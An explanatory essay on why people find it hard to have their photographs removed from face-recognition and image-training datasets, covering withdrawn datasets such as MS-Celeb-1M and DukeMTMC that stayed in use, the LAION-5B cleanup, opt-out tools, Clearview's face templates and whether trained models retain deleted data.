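The GDPR requires a controller that deletes someone's data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The makers of a dataset that anyone can download usually have no list of who has downloaded it. Scheuerman and colleagues note that researchers often download a dataset once and never check which pictures have since disappeared from the web.

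### Finding the collection

People who took part in Sony's FHIBE have a signed form and a contact address. If they ask for their pictures to be removed, Sony has to find them and notify the dataset's users. A guest in a photo scraped from the web has no form or contact address, and must find out that the collection exists before asking for removal.

To find out how hard that is, Scheuerman and colleagues sampled 125 datasets from a list of 2,227: the ten most cited, 27 that they or others had already examined, and 88 chosen at random. They read the papers and websites about each dataset, and sometimes looked at the data itself, to find where a person would lose track of a picture. Because they picked some datasets for being popular or controversial, their percentages describe the sample better than the whole field.

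For 24 of the datasets, the makers gave no source or said only that the pictures came from the internet. Anyone could download 75 of the datasets without signing anything, so nobody could later work out who had a copy. Another 22 drew on older datasets, and a picture could pass through several in turn. For example, DiveFace's pictures came from MegaFace, whose pictures came from the Flickr collection YFCC-100M. When MegaFace closed, DiveFace's makers switched to the same pictures in the Flickr collection.

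Only three datasets came with a way to have pictures removed. Two of these were for copyright owners, which would not have helped the guest. The third, for Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity deepfake videos, was open to requests from the people shown, and celebrities are the people most likely to hear that they are in a dataset.

The guest's situation may be common. Harvey found that weddings are the most common source of photographs in datasets of this kind, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*.

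### Datasets that stayed in use after their makers withdrew them

If a dataset's makers withdraw the whole collection, the people in it don't have to ask for their pictures to be removed. In 2019, after press reports about how others were using the datasets, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, which contained footage of its students.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured how often papers used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. For each dataset, they gathered about 1,400 papers that cited it or something made from it, read a fifth of them, and recorded which ones had used the data. In that sample, papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used MS-Celeb-1M or its offshoots 54 times and DukeMTMC or its offshoots 73 times. Multiplying by five to account for the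 unread papers gives about 270 and 365 uses that year.

Some of those researchers had probably finished their experiments before the withdrawals. But Peng and colleagues consider their counts minimums, because they kept finding offshoots that were not on their list. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, their blog post about the same research, reports that at least 135 papers using the Duke data came out after its removal.

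MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public download sites, and five derived datasets containing its pictures were also available. Peng and colleagues found 20 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that still offered models trained on it. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 projects had released such models under licences that permit commercial use.

Researchers may also not have known that they were supposed to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over", and never said publicly that people should delete their copies. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, gives lack of consent as the reason for the removal. At Duke, the professor apologised in the student newspaper, which a researcher in another country was unlikely to read.

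A clear request to stop using the dataset might have worked better, though the evidence is thin. In June 2020, the makers of Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures, asked everyone to stop using it and delete it. Scheuerman and colleagues counted 148 papers citing it that year and 145 the next. Over the same period, citations of DukeMTMC rose from 405 to 552. But a paper can cite a dataset to criticise it, so citations are a poor measure of use.

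*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had first identified. But the later search relied on the dataset's name, and most people now use its pictures under other names. One derived dataset, MS1MV3, contains 5.1 million of the pictures, and *MSConv* (2025), a paper on a new face recognition method, calls it widely used.

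*Beyond Real Faces* lists the status of 16 large datasets of real faces. Three were never public, and the original makers no longer distribute ten others, though copies of such datasets often reappear online. One of the three still officially available, MS1MV2, is derived from MS-Celeb-1M, so anyone who looks for an official dataset may end up with pictures that Microsoft withdrew in 2019.

Researchers keep using old data partly because they can't easily show that a new method beats earlier ones if they test it on different footage. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025), which covers software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras, compares methods on DukeMTMC because it is one of the two datasets that the reviewed papers used most. The review also mentions that Duke has withdrawn the dataset.

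Conference organisers can discourage the use of withdrawn datasets more easily than the datasets' makers can. In 2019 the organisers of an event at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had planned to use DukeMTMC. They switched to a dataset from China because the Duke data was in "legal limbo", according to Biometric Update's account of a talk by Harvey. The switch was quick, though the pedestrians in the new footage may not have consented either. CVPR and another major conference, ICCV, now caution researchers against using withdrawn data.

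Despite this caution, the practice continues. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026) introduces a test of software that hides people's identities in pictures. The test uses pictures from MegaFace and MS1MV2, and its makers acknowledge that the people in them did not consent individually. They restrict access and forbid using the pictures to identify anyone. Improving this software could protect many people, which is a much better reason for using such data than most. But the people in the pictures still had no say, and computer-generated faces might have worked for part of the project.

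A person may also be in several datasets at once. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) compared the people in MS1MV3 with those in WebFace42M, the cleaned version of WebFace260M. The software matched 82,780 of MS1MV3's roughly 93,400 people (89%) to someone in WebFace42M. Even if every copy of MS-Celeb-1M and its offshoots were deleted, most of the people in MS1MV3 would still be in WebFace42M.

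### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In September 2022 a California artist who goes by Lapine found photographs of her medical treatment in LAION-5B. Her doctor had taken them in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). She had explicitly refused to let anyone share them, according to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022).

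The surgeon died in 2018, and nobody knows how the pictures got online. Biometric Update's *private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* also reports that Ars Technica found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

In Lapine's case, a LAION developer replied that the hosting website was responsible. Only that website could take the pictures off the web, but LAION could have deleted the rows in its own dataset, and Lapine could still have asked the website to remove the pictures.

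LAION did delete rows after the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found 1,673 references to images of child abuse in LAION-5B in December 2023. LAION again said that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web". But it took the dataset offline and asked users to stop using it and delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had worked with the Stanford group and two child protection organisations, using lists of web addresses and hashes of suspected abuse images. Because LAION's table also contains addresses and hashes, a program could compare it with the lists without anyone looking at the pictures. LAION removed 2,236 links.

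This method takes little computation and is fairly reliable, but it finds only pictures that someone has already listed. Child protection organisations keep such lists of abuse images, but nobody keeps one of leaked medical photographs or family snapshots, so Lapine and the wedding guest would each have to report their own pictures.

The cleaned version also does not replace copies of the old one that people downloaded before December 2023. LAION can ask them to delete those copies but cannot check that they have.

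### Opt-out tools

Several tools let people find or remove their pictures, but each requires something that a person in someone else's photo may not know or have. Exposing.ai's search, for example, needs the uploader's Flickr username. Have I Been Trained, which Lapine used, lets people upload a picture and see whether it, or something similar, is in LAION-5B, but someone who has never heard of LAION-5B has no reason to try it.

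LAION had a search page that found pictures from a written description. Its developers saw it as a way for people to find their own pictures, but Hong and colleagues point out that strangers could use it to find other people's. The page is now offline, but anyone with the code can run the search on their own computer.

CommonPool also has a removal tool. Hugging Face, the website that distributes its table, works with Spawning AI, a company that lets people search for their information and ask for its removal. Removal can keep a picture from users who download the table later, but it does not affect copies already downloaded.

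Website owners can add a tag to individual pictures, meaning programs should not copy them. CommonPool's download program skips pictures with this tag unless the user turns that setting off. In Hong and colleagues' download, it skipped about 51,000 of 12.8 million pictures, or 0.4%, because of these tags. The program ignores robots.txt, the file that covers a whole site, so an owner has to tag every picture. A guest pictured in a friend's post cannot add the tag to it.

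Clearview, a face search engine, finds people by face rather than by name, so it needs a person's photograph to know what to delete. People who opt out because they object to Clearview measuring their faces have to send it a clear picture to measure. The request may also give Clearview their name.

Deleting the matches once would not keep the guest out of Clearview's database for long, because the company keeps adding images and any of them might show the guest. To block new pictures of the guest, Clearview has to keep a template of the guest's face and check new faces against it. The guest must choose between leaving a template with the company permanently and asking for deletion again every few months.

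A law could reduce this problem by forbidding the company to use the template for anything except blocking, but the guest would still have to trust a company that had collected the pictures without asking. If the company had to ask people before including them, it would need to keep templates only of those who agreed.

### What a model keeps

A model stores what it learns from its training pictures in millions or billions of numbers, called weights, rather than as separate picture files. During training, a program shows the model a picture, measures the error in its answer, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce that error. After many pictures, each weight reflects all of them a little. If the developer then deletes the guest's photograph, the weights do not change, and nobody can identify the part that came from the guest.

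The guest's picture usually cannot be recovered from the weights, but Hong and colleagues cite research that recovered more than a thousand training pictures from image generators, some of them almost identical to the originals. Such collections hold billions of pictures, so the risk to any one person is small, though it would matter more to Lapine than to most people.

Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the only sure way to remove what a model has learned from someone's data is to retrain it without that data. Retraining a large model for each request would cost far too much. Before training, a developer can split the data into, say, 20 parts and train a separate small model on each. Deleting a picture then requires retraining only one of the 20 models, though small models trained on less data are often less accurate. Developers can also collect requests and leave all of those pictures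 out of the next model. This is much cheaper but leaves the current model unchanged.

When a developer deletes a photograph but keeps the model trained on it, how much the remaining model matters depends on why the person objects. Someone who fears that strangers will find the photograph has most reason to worry about copies and face search engines, because a model trained on millions of faces reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But someone who does not want to help build face recognition for the police gains little from the deletion.

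American legal settlements can cover the software as well as the data, as hiQ's with LinkedIn did. Deleting the data alone does not undo training already done with it, as in the OkCupid case, where Clarifai trained on photographs it says it has since deleted.

An order to delete pictures and face templates is enough for a search engine like Clearview, since its searches cannot work without them. A developer that has finished training a model loses almost nothing by deleting the pictures, so a regulator that wants to take away the benefit has to include the model in the order. Destroying a model because of one person's picture would be disproportionate, especially if thousands of people rely on it. It is much easier to justify when a company broke its own promises to most of the people in the data, because if deleting the photographs were enough, a company could break its promises, train the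 model and keep it.

Even an order that covers the model works only while no one else has a copy. The Stanford researchers recommended that developers withdraw image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. The AI company Runway later removed one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded it could still use it.
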